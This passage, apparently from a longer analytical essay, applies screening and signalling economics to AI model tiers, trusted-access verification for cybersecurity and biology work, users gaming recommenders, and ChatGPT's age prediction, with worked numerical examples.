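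This works only if the burden deters the right people. Kleven and Kopczuk (2008), in *Transfer Program Complexity and the Take Up of Social Benefits*, model complicated applications as a by-product of attempts to screen more strictly. They count eligible people who don't claim because of the complexity as classification errors, just like eligible people who are wrongly rejected. Self-selection can therefore misclassify people too. If an assistant offers fuller medical answers only through a setting three pages deep, the users who find it will be those who are good at finding settings, who may not be those who most want the answers.

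### A pricing example

To see how a menu affects users, suppose a single provider sells an assistant in basic and premium versions. A version of quality q is worth θq to a user of type θ and costs the provider q²/2 to supply. Sixty percent of users have θ = 2, and the rest have θ = 3. The provider knows these shares but not any individual user's type.

If the provider could infer types perfectly, it would sell type 2 a quality of 2, since further improvement would cost more than it is worth to her. It would charge 4, the product's full value to her. It would sell type 3 a quality of 3 for 9, again the full value. But if it offered these two versions as a menu, type 3 would gain nothing from the premium version and 3 × 2 − 4 = 2 from the basic one, so everyone would buy basic.

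To sell the premium version, the provider has to leave type 3 at least as much surplus as she could get from the basic one. Type 2 pays her full value, so the basic price is p_L = 2q_L. A type 3 user who bought the basic version would keep 3q_L − 2q_L = q_L. The highest premium price that stops her from switching is therefore p_H = 3q_H − q_L, which means that every unit of quality in the basic version lowers the premium price by one. The provider's average profit per user is

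0.6(2q_L − q_L²/2) + 0.4(3q_H − q_L − q_H²/2)

The provider's profit is highest when q_H = 3 and 0.6(2 − q_L) = 0.4. The left side of the second equation is what the provider gains by improving the basic version slightly, and the right side is what it loses on the premium price. This gives q_L = 1.33, prices of 2.67 and 7.67, and a surplus of 1.33 for type 3. Economists call this surplus an *information rent* because she gets it only if the provider doesn't know her type.

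The table compares this menu with perfect inference and with the most profitable menu that keeps the basic version at a quality of 2. Profit and surplus are averages per user.

| Arrangement | Basic version | Premium version | Profit | Users' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximizing menu | 1.33 for 2.67 | 3 for 7.67 | 2.33 | 0.53 | 2.87 |
| Menu with basic quality kept at 2 | 2 for 4 | 3 for 7 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 3.00 |
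| Perfect inference | 2 for 4 | 3 for 9 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

Better inference can increase efficiency and still leave users worse off. Perfect inference raises the total surplus from 2.87 to 3.00, because the provider no longer has a reason to make the basic version worse, but it reduces the users' share from 0.53 to zero. The menu in the middle row achieves the same total without inference and gives users more than either alternative. The provider would not choose that menu, because it would earn 0.13 less per user than it does from the menu with the worse basic version.

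Real inference is imperfect, so the provider might recognize only some users. Bergemann, Heumann and Wang (2024), in *Screening and Segmenting*, studied sellers that divide buyers into groups and offer each group its own menu. With two types and this cost function, dividing users can raise their total surplus only if

(θ_H − θ_L) × (share of high types / share of low types) > θ_L / 2

Here the left side is 0.67 and the right side is 1, so any grouping that gives the provider more information about types will reduce users' average surplus. For example, if the provider recognized a quarter of the type 3 users, it would charge them their full value. It would also improve the basic version to 1.5 for everyone else, because fewer premium sales would be at risk. The unrecognized type 3 users would gain a little, but users' average surplus would drop to 0.45.

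The result changes if more than half of users are type 3. If 60% are, the ordinary menu has a basic version of quality 0.5 and gives users an average surplus of 0.30. If the provider recognized a third of the type 3 users and sold to them separately, it would raise the basic quality to 1 for everyone else, and average surplus would rise to 0.40. So partial inference can benefit users as a group, though it leaves the recognized users worse off. A provider free to choose would recognize everyone, since that earns it the most.

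The example also assumes a single provider. If competition forced prices down to cost, the basic version would have a quality of 2 and a price of 2, and the premium version a quality of 3 and a price of 4.5. Type 2 users would choose basic and type 3 users premium, and together they would keep the whole surplus of 3.00. The provider in the example makes its basic version worse because it has market power. Competing insurers, by contrast, have to restrict cover because a high-risk customer costs more to serve than a low-risk one with the same policy.

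### Making one option worse to sell another

Sellers sometimes make a product worse on purpose. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) describes a cheap laser printer that IBM launched in 1990. It was half as fast as the expensive model. *PC Magazine* found that the two printers were identical except for chips IBM had added to slow the cheap one down. IBM could then sell to customers on small budgets without tempting businesses to buy the cheap model.

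*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) documents many cases of sellers deliberately damaging a product to create a lower-priced version. It shows that this can leave everyone better off, since the seller might otherwise offer only the expensive version and lose the customers who could not afford it. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee) shows that selling the damaged version is unprofitable if it is worth the same fraction of the full version to every buyer and damaging it saves no money. In the pricing example, a drop in quality reduces the product's value to both types by the same fraction, so the provider lowers basic quality only because quality is expensive to supply. A provider that leaves a feature that costs nothing to supply out of its basic plan therefore probably expects premium users to care about that feature disproportionately.

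A user who picks the basic plan has made a real choice, but the provider designed the alternatives with its own revenue in mind. This weakens the claim that tailoring is legitimate whenever the user chose it. The user has good reason to accept the result if the options differ because they cost different amounts to provide or suit different people, but much less reason if the provider made one option poor only to make another look worth paying for.

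### How AI providers design their tiers

Subscription plans for AI assistants are screening menus in this sense. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, model a provider whose users have many different tasks and know privately what each task is worth to them. Providers measure usage in tokens, which are fragments of text. In principle, a user's type is a long list of values, one for each task. But under the production function they use, a single number sums up her demand. In the simplest version, where a user has a share s of all possible tasks and each is worth w to her, their worked example gives

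θ = w√s

*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025; revised March 2026) finds that the best contract for the provider is a prepaid budget that users spend as they like. A lawyer who values a quarter of the tasks at 0.8 each and a student who values all of them at 0.4 each both have θ = 0.4, so they buy the same package of tokens.

This is good for privacy, because the provider learns from a user's plan roughly how much computation she wants and nothing about her profession. It also makes the plan of little use for tailoring answers. A provider that wants to know whether she needs clinical detail has to offer her another choice or infer it. Knowing more can also increase what a provider earns. In the worked example, a provider that sells tokens without controlling which tasks they are used for earns about 10% less than one that can specify in the contract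 how they are divided among tasks.

Actual plans roughly match what the theory predicts. In the Toulouse School of Economics interview *How should AI be priced?* (2026), Smolin points to Anthropic's paid plans, which ran from $20 to $200 a month and offered the same family of models with different amounts of usage. OpenAI's more expensive plans also unlocked stronger models. The prices fit the theory less well. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a subscriber who used all of a $200 plan would consume about $8,000 of usage a month from Anthropic, or $14,000 from OpenAI, at the prices developers pay. A provider trying to maximize current profit would probably not sell on those terms. Smolin similarly reads the flat per-token prices for developers as a sign that companies want growth more than immediate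 profit.

The same estimates suggest that AI subscriptions resemble insurance. Heavy users cost more to serve than light users on the same plan, and SemiAnalysis calculates that OpenAI starts to lose money on its lower paid plans if subscribers use more than 11.4% of their allowance. Usage limits work like the cap on cheap insurance, because they make the low-priced plan unattractive to the customers who would cost the most. Some light users probably run into these limits on unusually busy days, which is a drawback of choosing from the same menu as heavy users.

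Advertising again raises the question of damaged goods. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, people who dislike ads can upgrade to Plus or Pro, or stay on the free tier without ads if they accept fewer messages a day. These options separate people by how much they mind ads, either by charging them or by limiting their messages. Unlike an ordeal, the lower limit saves OpenAI money because it has fewer messages to answer.

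*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) analyzes such menus for a provider with no competitors. Ads bring in revenue but make the service less useful, for example because users trust a sponsored recommendation less. Compared with a menu that has no ads, some people on the fully ad-supported plan gain, since ads pay for a service they would not otherwise get. The middle plans get worse, which gives premium subscribers less reason to switch down, so the provider can charge them more for the same ad-free service. This is the mechanism from the pricing example, where lowering basic quality from 2 to 1.33 raised the premium price from 7 to 7.67. In some of the paper's settings, users do best under a moderate limit on ads, because a complete ban would remove the revenue that pays for the cheapest service. These results come from a model that assumes the provider commits to its menu and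 that better service makes ads more valuable.

A seller can sometimes sort customers without deliberately making an option worse. Developers can buy access to the same model at several speeds, and the slow tiers, which use leftover capacity, cost roughly half the standard price, according to *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (2025). These tiers are cheaper because they cost less to run, so the provider doesn't need to degrade them, and patient customers choose them willingly. In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, buyers reveal how urgent their work is by choosing between fast and slow hardware, and the seller has to screen them only for how much they would pay.

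### When the options are free

Most of the settings in an assistant are even further from the insurance market. A ChatGPT user pays nothing extra for the Efficient personality, and she has nothing to gain by choosing Quirky if she dislikes jokes. Her preference is a matter of fit rather than of more or less quality. If θ is the amount of detail she wants and x is the amount she gets, her utility might be

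u = −(x − θ)²

which is highest when x = θ. If the provider also wants her to be satisfied, it can offer every level of detail and let her choose. She picks the level that suits her, and nobody else's choice affects what she gets. The incentive constraint holds automatically, so the provider doesn't need a burden or a degraded option. The argument that menus sort people only at a cost therefore does not apply to most choices of style.

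Better inference is also less dangerous here. Users lost their surplus in the pricing example because the provider used what it knew about them to set individual prices. If an assistant charges everyone the same and correctly infers how much detail a user wants, it takes nothing from the user. Objections to such an inference have to rest on its errors, its secrecy or what it implies about the user.

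But the provider's interests are not always this close to the user's. Detailed answers and long reasoning use more computation, so a provider that charges a flat subscription price has some reason to steer users toward brevity, which it can do through the default. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that sets a default amount of reasoning and users who can keep it, change it or leave the service. The default affects how much reasoning users get only if they value the convenience of not changing it. Otherwise, anyone who stays gets the amount she would have picked herself. Settings that control permission are different again, since some users gain by giving a false age.

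Free settings also depend on people knowing their own type, which screening models usually assume. Rothschild and Stiglitz call it a "bald assumption" that customers know their accident risk and insurers do not. A newly diagnosed patient may not know whether she wants the clinical version until she has read it, and a model that has seen thousands of similar questions might guess better than she can. Bergemann and colleagues drop the assumption and let the seller decide how much buyers learn about what a product is worth to them. In their model, the seller profits most by keeping buyers partly uninformed and offering fewer options. An assistant's provider has similar power, because it writes the descriptions of its settings and decides whether users can preview them. Users can choose much better when they can compare the short and full answers to their own questions than when they see only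 the labels.

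## When do users have reason to misreport or disguise themselves?

A user choosing among ChatGPT's personalities gains nothing by misstating her taste, but a user who says she is a nurse may have a reason to lie if the assistant tells nurses drug doses that it withholds from other people. Both users' statements are *cheap talk*, which means that anyone can make them without effort or penalty and nobody can check them.

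An unverified statement is informative only to the extent that the speaker and listener want the same thing. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on what the sender says. When neither can gain by behaving differently, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as their preferences become more similar.

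For example, suppose a question needs between 0 and 1 units of computation, with every amount equally likely. The provider charges a flat subscription and wants to supply exactly what the question needs, while the user wants 0.1 more than that. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between what it wants and what the user gets. If the provider believed any number the user gave, she would add 0.1 to it, so the provider can't trust exact numbers. But it can still learn whether the question is easy or hard. Suppose it supplies 0.15 for "easy" and 0.65 for "hard". A user whose question needs 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so she doesn't mind which she says. Users with easier questions prefer to say "easy", and users with harder ones prefer "hard". The provider has no reason to change the two amounts, because they are the average needs of the two groups.

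If the user wanted only 0.05 extra, she could usefully distinguish three levels of difficulty. If she wanted 0.25 extra or more, the provider could learn nothing from what she said. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that the sender can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, but that messages convey no information when one side's gain is the other's loss. Choosing a tone is close to the first case. Falsely claiming a profession to get help with an attack is close to the second, and it also hurts real professionals, because the assistant has to discount what they say too.

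### Making a false claim expensive

Suppose detailed help with sensitive work is worth 4 to a professional and 5 to someone who would misuse it. If users can get the help just by claiming to be professionals, both will make the claim. Charging for the help would not keep the misuser out, because the misuser is willing to pay more. An ordeal that requires equal effort from everyone would fail for the same reason.

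The provider needs a check that costs the misuser more than it costs the professional. Suppose passing it costs the professional 1, because she already has a license and an employer who will vouch for her, and costs the misuser, who has neither, 6. The table shows what each gains after costs.

| What the provider requires | Professional gains | Misuser gains | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free claim | 4 | 5 | Both |
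| A fee of 4.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | Only the misuser |
| A check that costs them 1 and 6 | 3 | −1 | Only the professional |
| The same check, when a false credential costs 2 | 3 | 3 | Both |

The check works if passing it costs the professional less than 4 and the misuser more than 5. If the misuser can get a false credential for 2, the check fails. It also leaves the professional worse off than free access would, because she has spent 1 on proof that no longer distinguishes her from the misuser.

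A provider can make false credentials less attractive by catching some of the people who use them. Let *p* be the chance that it catches the misuser before he gets any help, and let *L* be the further penalty he then suffers. His expected gain is

5(1 − p) − 2 − pL

which is negative when p > 3/(5 + L). If the penalty is 1, the provider has to catch more than half of misusers. If it is 5, catching more than 30% is enough.

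Even a check that works perfectly may not be worth having. Suppose 99 of every 100 applicants are professionals, and the check places a burden of 1 on each of them. Their total burden is 99, and it keeps out one misuser. Leaving aside his own gain, the check is worthwhile only if he would have caused more than 99 in harm. That could easily be true of help with cyberattacks or dangerous pathogens, but it is never true of a choice of tone. The burden also varies among professionals. A freelancer with no employer to vouch for her might face a burden of 5 and so give up on help worth 4 to her, although she is as honest as everyone who passed.

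### How AI companies verify users for sensitive work

OpenAI and Anthropic relax some of their safeguards for people who can show that they do legitimate security work. Inference from a request would be a poor substitute, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to attack it. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argues that risk depends on who the user is as well as on what the model can do. It also says it would rather rely on objective criteria, such as identity checks, than decide case by case who gets to defend themselves. This is partly an argument about legitimacy, since an applicant can see what she has to prove, which she could not if a hidden classifier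 judged her wording.

OpenAI now calls its program Daybreak. Everyone gets the standard safeguards, and two further levels relax them. OpenAI says individuals can apply for the Blue level, which covers defensive work, if they have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. The Red level covers authorized attacks on systems to test their defenses, and only organizations can apply, with stronger verification. A contract or purchase does not guarantee access. This fits the example, in which willingness to pay is not evidence in an applicant's favor.

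Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and higher tiers require more proof. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, with a photo ID and a description of their work. Organizations that want the middle tier need evidence such as professional certifications, published research or redacted reports of past tests. For the highest tier, which covers testing of systems such as power grids, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. It aims to decide on the lowest tier in two days and the middle tier in two weeks, but sets no target for the highest. It prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A working tester already has most of this evidence, so gathering it takes her little effort.

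A contract can deter lying even before anyone checks. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Under its terms, false or misleading information is a material breach, for which OpenAI can end access and take legal action. Applicants can still lie, so their statements aren't proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this kind of communication between cheap talk, where people can lie freely, and verifiable disclosure, where they can withhold information but cannot lie.

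Both companies can also withdraw access later. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can monitor for misuse, and it bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and physical damage. In the example, monitoring raises *p* and enforcement raises *L*. The professional also gives up some privacy in order to be believed.

Honest applicants face other difficulties too. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, which is why OpenAI offers verification. But verification can also go wrong. OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access after finding a technical error in its own process, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot override a verification decision.

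Some applicants are rejected for reasons unrelated to honesty. In October 2026 Anthropic listed several, including an organization's legal environment and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria are closer to tags than to tests, because an organization cannot change them by providing better evidence. The programs therefore combine self-selection, in which applicants choose a tier and prove they qualify, with judgments about the kind of organization they work for.

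### When people learn which signals count

Inference doesn't rely on the user's claims, but it prevents deception only while she doesn't know which signals matter, or doesn't care. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school admitted children based on how many books their parents owned, parents could fill their attics with books that nobody would read.

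Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule, *f*, which gives +1 to people it accepts and −1 to people it rejects. The Contestant has features *x*, such as a number of books, and can change them to *y* at a cost of c(x, y). He chooses the features

Δ(x) = argmax over y of [f(y) − c(x, y)]

Acceptance raises a person's payoff from −1 to +1, so someone the rule would reject changes his features whenever he can gain acceptance that way for less than 2 units of payoff. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

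The Jury can often do this by raising the threshold. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents are willing to buy up to 50 more. If the school requires 150, only families that already had at least 100 can qualify. The school gets exactly the children it wanted, but a family with 100 books has to buy 50 it has no use for. This waste does not count against the rule in this model, because the Jury cares only about accuracy.

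A stricter threshold does not help when a signal is very easy to fake. Anyone who wants an assistant to take her for a doctor can use medical vocabulary, and requiring more of it would exclude real doctors who write plainly. Inference is more reliable when it rests on evidence that takes effort to fake. An impostor would have to work to produce the year of questions about shifts and patients that a real nurse builds up without trying.

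To test how much the burden of changing a signal matters, Hardt and colleagues used 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that removing a link would burden a spammer ten times as much as adding words, since the link may be the point of the message. Their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the estimates of these burdens were wrong. The reviews were real, but the researchers calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing it.

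Companies often keep their classifiers secret to prevent gaming, but Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. They acknowledge that some classifiers may need secrecy to work well. This creates a conflict for silent tailoring, since telling users which cues an assistant relies on would make the tailoring both easier to accept and easier to game.

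### Users who steer a recommender

People also change their behavior when they have nothing to gain except better recommendations. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) recruited 750 people to use a music player that looked like an ordinary streaming service, and analyzed the behavior of 657 of them. The researchers told half the participants they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half the study was about what music people in general like.

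Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second, Cen and colleagues told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. They gave a third group no new information. Everyone heard randomly selected songs, so differences between the groups could not come from the music.

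The group that heard about likes and dislikes used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, about 3 more than the uninformed group. The group that heard about listening time used them on an average of 6.4 songs, about 3 fewer than the uninformed group. The instructions about listening time did not mention likes, so participants seem to have concluded by themselves that the buttons mattered less.

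Expecting recommendations also led participants to like or dislike 3.6 more songs and to make 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song. They spent less time per song on average, apparently because they were training the algorithm instead of enjoying the music.

One result fits this explanation less well. If people were trying to steer their recommendations, the information about likes should have had the most effect on those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no strong evidence of this. They suggest that participants already believed likes were the best way to influence an algorithm. Instructions about listening time also had no clear effect on how long people listened, though they may have made listening times more varied.

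In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on real platforms. The figure is rough, because ChatGPT sorted the written answers and the survey question gave examples of the behavior. But the answers show how misleading the signals can be. Some people ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. Others gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk. Several used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

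These users did not object to the recommender's purpose, but they expected it to infer too much from their behavior, so they compensated in advance. A ChatGPT user might start to do the same after she asks about a present for her nephew and finds that ChatGPT has recorded it as her own taste. When people press "like" to tell the system what they want, inference has become an awkward form of self-selection, and a setting marked "more punk" would serve them better. However, music is a low-stakes case, and Cen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to more serious ones.

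### Should a user be honest with a system that wants to help?

The people in the survey relied on intuition, but a user can sometimes be right to mislead a system designed only to serve her. Eliaz and Spiegler (2018), in *The Model Selection Curse*, study a user who reports one yes-or-no fact about herself to a statistical system. The system uses noisy data about other people to estimate how that fact affects what she needs, then acts on her behalf. Because a small sample can show effects that aren't real, the system ignores the fact unless the estimated effect is large enough.

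As a hypothetical example, suppose the ideal answer to a medical question is 11 sentences long for people with nursing training and 10 for everyone else. The system has one observation from each group. Each observation has a 90% chance of being 1 sentence too low and a 10% chance of being 9 too high, so the errors average zero. The system takes training into account only if the two observations differ by at least 10 sentences.

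The system uses a nurse's answer only when its observation for nurses is too high and its observation for everyone else is too low. It then gives nurses 20 sentences and everyone else 9. A nurse who tells the truth gets 9 sentences too many, while one who denies her training gets 2 too few. In all other cases the system ignores her answer and gives everyone the same length. So a nurse who knows how the system works and that training makes little difference is better off lying, because her answer matters only when the system has overestimated its importance.

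Eliaz and Spiegler compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the prize is worth. They show that the problem arises only with both noisy data and a rule for leaving facts out. It disappears if errors are symmetric, meaning that an error of a given size is as likely to be too high as too low. If errors are asymmetric, it can persist however much data the system has.

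The result also assumes equally many observations from each group. Suppose a system uses every fact it is given but has observed one nurse and 100 other people, and the variance of a single observation is 4. The expected squared error is 4 for a nurse who tells the truth. If she lies, it falls to 1² + 4/100 = 1.04, because the system has far more observations of the other group. A user with an unusual background could therefore get better answers by claiming an ordinary one.

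Few users could do these calculations. Eliaz and Spiegler reply that users can experiment, for example by deleting their cookies and seeing whether the recommendations improve, and that firms could sell advice on what to report, as they already do for search rankings. Their model shows that honesty can be a mistake even when the system's objective matches the user's, but it is far simpler than a language model, so it does not show that users of current assistants should lie.

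### When silence counts against a user

A user who doesn't want to lie can say nothing, but when people can prove what they say, their silence also reveals something. Economists trace this argument to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose five users have trust scores from 1 to 5, each has a certificate that proves her score, and a provider gives each as much access as it thinks her score deserves.

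If nobody shows a certificate, the provider assumes each user has the average score, 3. The users with 4 and 5 can do better, so they show theirs. The average among the rest is now 2, so the user with 3 shows hers. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the user with 2 does the same. Only the user with 1 has nothing to gain by showing hers, and the provider can infer her score from her silence. This process, called *unraveling*, reveals every score even though the provider never required anyone to disclose anything.

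Unraveling can stop early or never start:

- **Proof is costly.** If showing a certificate costs 1.2, the users with 5 and 4 still do it. The average among the others is then 2, so the user with 3 would gain only 1, and she stays silent.
- **Some people have no proof.** If half the users at every score have no certificate, certificate holders with 1 or 2 can hide among them. The provider would treat everyone silent as about 2.6, which is unfair to an expert who scores 5 and has nothing to show for it.
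- **There is no agreed ranking.** A user who wants short answers is no better or worse than one who wants long ones, so a provider has no bad news to read into an untouched setting.
- **The provider does not act on silence.** It may fail to notice it, or it may promise to treat people who say nothing as well as it did before.

Verified access to sensitive help meets the conditions for at least some unraveling. Suppose 99 professionals and one misuser ask for such help. If 90 of the professionals get verified, the misuser is one of the ten people left, and the provider has more reason to refuse them all. If it does, the nine unverified professionals lose help they used to get, even though they have done nothing differently.

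How much this matters depends on what unverified users can still do. Anthropic says that nobody needs verification for everyday work such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws, and that applicants it turns down can keep using its generally available models. OpenAI's standard level also covers code review and patching. As long as the companies keep to this, people who do ordinary work have a real choice about whether to verify. Penetration testers, whose job is to attack systems with their owners' permission, have much less of a choice. Age verification could raise the same problem for far more people. If nearly all adults proved their age, an assistant would have some reason to treat anyone who declined as a child.

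## What does age checking in ChatGPT show?

OpenAI uses both what ChatGPT users say and what it infers to establish their age. It starts with the age a user gives when opening an account, then checks it against a prediction based on how they use the account. Adults can verify their age if the prediction is wrong, but OpenAI does not ask most adults for proof.

### From a stated age to a predicted one

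Before 2026, ChatGPT's protections for teenagers depended mainly on the age users stated. A 13-year-old who wanted the adult version only had to enter an earlier year of birth. The method failed for the minors who most wanted adult access, because they had a reason to lie and could do so easily.

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* announced a different approach. A month earlier, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued the company, claiming that ChatGPT's conversational warmth encouraged their son to kill himself, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). OpenAI said that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. It would treat users as under 18 whenever it was unsure of their age, and give adults ways to prove theirs.

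The rollout began on January 20, 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and stated age. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. OpenAI does not say how much each signal counts, which makes the system harder for minors to fool but prevents adults from finding out why it mistook them for minors. A teacher planning lessons for 13-year-olds, for example, could be mistaken for a minor because she raises many of the same topics as her pupils.

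In August 2026, OpenAI combined the protections with new study tools under the name ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users enter it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18.

### What changes for a flagged account

A flagged user keeps her account and can still ask questions, study and create things. ChatGPT limits some features and reduces her exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. The January list also included depictions of self-harm. She sees no ads. Most of these changes affect permission or substance, so a mistake can be worse for an adult than a badly chosen tone would be.

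OpenAI tells users about this tailoring. When a new prediction moves an account out of the adult version, OpenAI sends the user an email and a prompt to verify her age. Her settings also show which age category she is in, but OpenAI does not show her the evidence behind the prediction.

An adult can contest the result through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction, not the images, so a selfie may only replace a guess based on behavior with one based on a face. A document is stronger evidence because Persona reads the date of birth and compares its photo with the selfie.

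Once a user has verified her age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on her account. Unlike a preference for short answers, which might change, proof of adulthood never becomes outdated. But adults can't always verify their age, because the settings hide the option from accounts that OpenAI already classifies as 18 or older. That classification can change, so an adult who objects to age prediction may have to wait until OpenAI wrongly classifies her as under 18 before she can stop it by verifying her age. Until then, she can email OpenAI to object.

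### How often the predictions are wrong

OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction is imperfect but gives no error rate. The available figures come from press reports. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Business Today (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report of an error rate above 10%, along with OpenAI's reply that its system performs in line with industry standards. The second figure may measure the same error as the first. Neither figure shows how often the system classifies adults as minors.

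TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults, including paying subscribers, who were placed in the teen version. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) notes that YouTube's similar system had also mistaken many adults for minors. The complaints about ChatGPT show that it misclassifies some adults, but not how often.

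Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested for the opposite mistake, treating minors as adults. Its testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, during and after school hours, on subjects such as starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. The group's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that ChatGPT never asked the testers to verify their ages and moved none of the accounts to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13.

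ChatGPT did respond to what the testers said about themselves. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes a reply that began "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." The model adapted its answer to a 13-year-old while the account was still classified as an adult's. Inference within a conversation can evidently be separate from inference about an account, and only the account-level inference turned on the teen protections.

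The test involved a few accounts and testers imitating children, so we can't use it to estimate what share of minors the system misses. A real teenager would also leave more evidence over several months. But the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to choose the safer version when it lacks confidence or information. Perhaps the stated age of 19 outweighed everything else, in which case the system still relies heavily on the statement that OpenAI built it to check.

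### Why many flagged users could be adults

Even a fairly accurate system can flag more adults than minors, because ChatGPT probably has far more adult users. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of users are minors, and that the system catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults. Of every 2,000 users, it would flag 90 of the 100 minors and 95 of the 1,900 adults, so just over half of those flagged would be adults.

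The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Minors flagged per 100 users | Adults flagged per 100 users | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.5 | 4.75 | 51% |
| The system catches 88% of minors | 4.4 | 4.75 | 52% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of adults | 4.5 | 0.95 | 17% |
| It wrongly flags 10% of adults | 4.5 | 9.5 | 68% |
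| 15% of users are minors | 13.5 | 4.25 | 24% |

The second row uses the reported 12% miss rate, which hardly changes the result. The share depends much more on how often the system flags adults, which neither OpenAI nor the press reports disclose. Common Sense Media says more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. At that scale, wrongly flagging 5% of adults would affect more than 47 million people.

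Adults make up an even larger share of the people flagged by prediction alone when some minors state their real age. Suppose three of the five minors are honest when they sign up. ChatGPT puts them in the teen version without a prediction. The system then catches 1.8 of the other two and still flags 4.75 adults, so adults make up 73% of the accounts it moves to the teen version.

A high share of adults does not by itself mean that OpenAI has set the system badly. In the original example, the system protects 4.5 minors and inconveniences 4.75 adults. That is worthwhile if the protections work and protecting one minor matters slightly more than sparing one adult the inconvenience.

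The same reasoning explains why OpenAI might treat uncertain cases as minors. Let *m* be the probability that a user is a minor, *H* the harm of leaving a minor unprotected and *B* the burden on a misjudged adult. Flagging the user does more good than harm if

mH > (1 − m)B

If *H* is 19 times *B*, the system should flag anyone with more than a 5% chance of being a minor. If *H* is any larger, it should also flag every new user when its only information is that 5% of users are minors. Taken literally, OpenAI's rule about incomplete information would also flag all these new users. A reader commenting below Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* asks how long the "training wheels" would then stay on, and predicts that many adults would prefer to verify their age voluntarily.

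### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

Mistakes about age would have mattered more if OpenAI had gone ahead with its plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the plan in October 2025 as part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults". The company delayed the launch twice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In January 2026 OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan. According to The Decoder, they argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways around the safeguards.

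In March OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before it decided. The error rate was therefore one concern among several. In September there was still no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

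Adult mode would have given minors a stronger reason to pass as adults, and would have made each failure to detect a minor more serious. But minors might not have got in at the reported 12% miss rate. Business Today says the feature would probably have required users to verify that they were over 18. Adults who wanted it would have chosen to provide proof, as security researchers do when they apply for fewer restrictions, and everyone else could have ignored the check.

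### Who has to prove what

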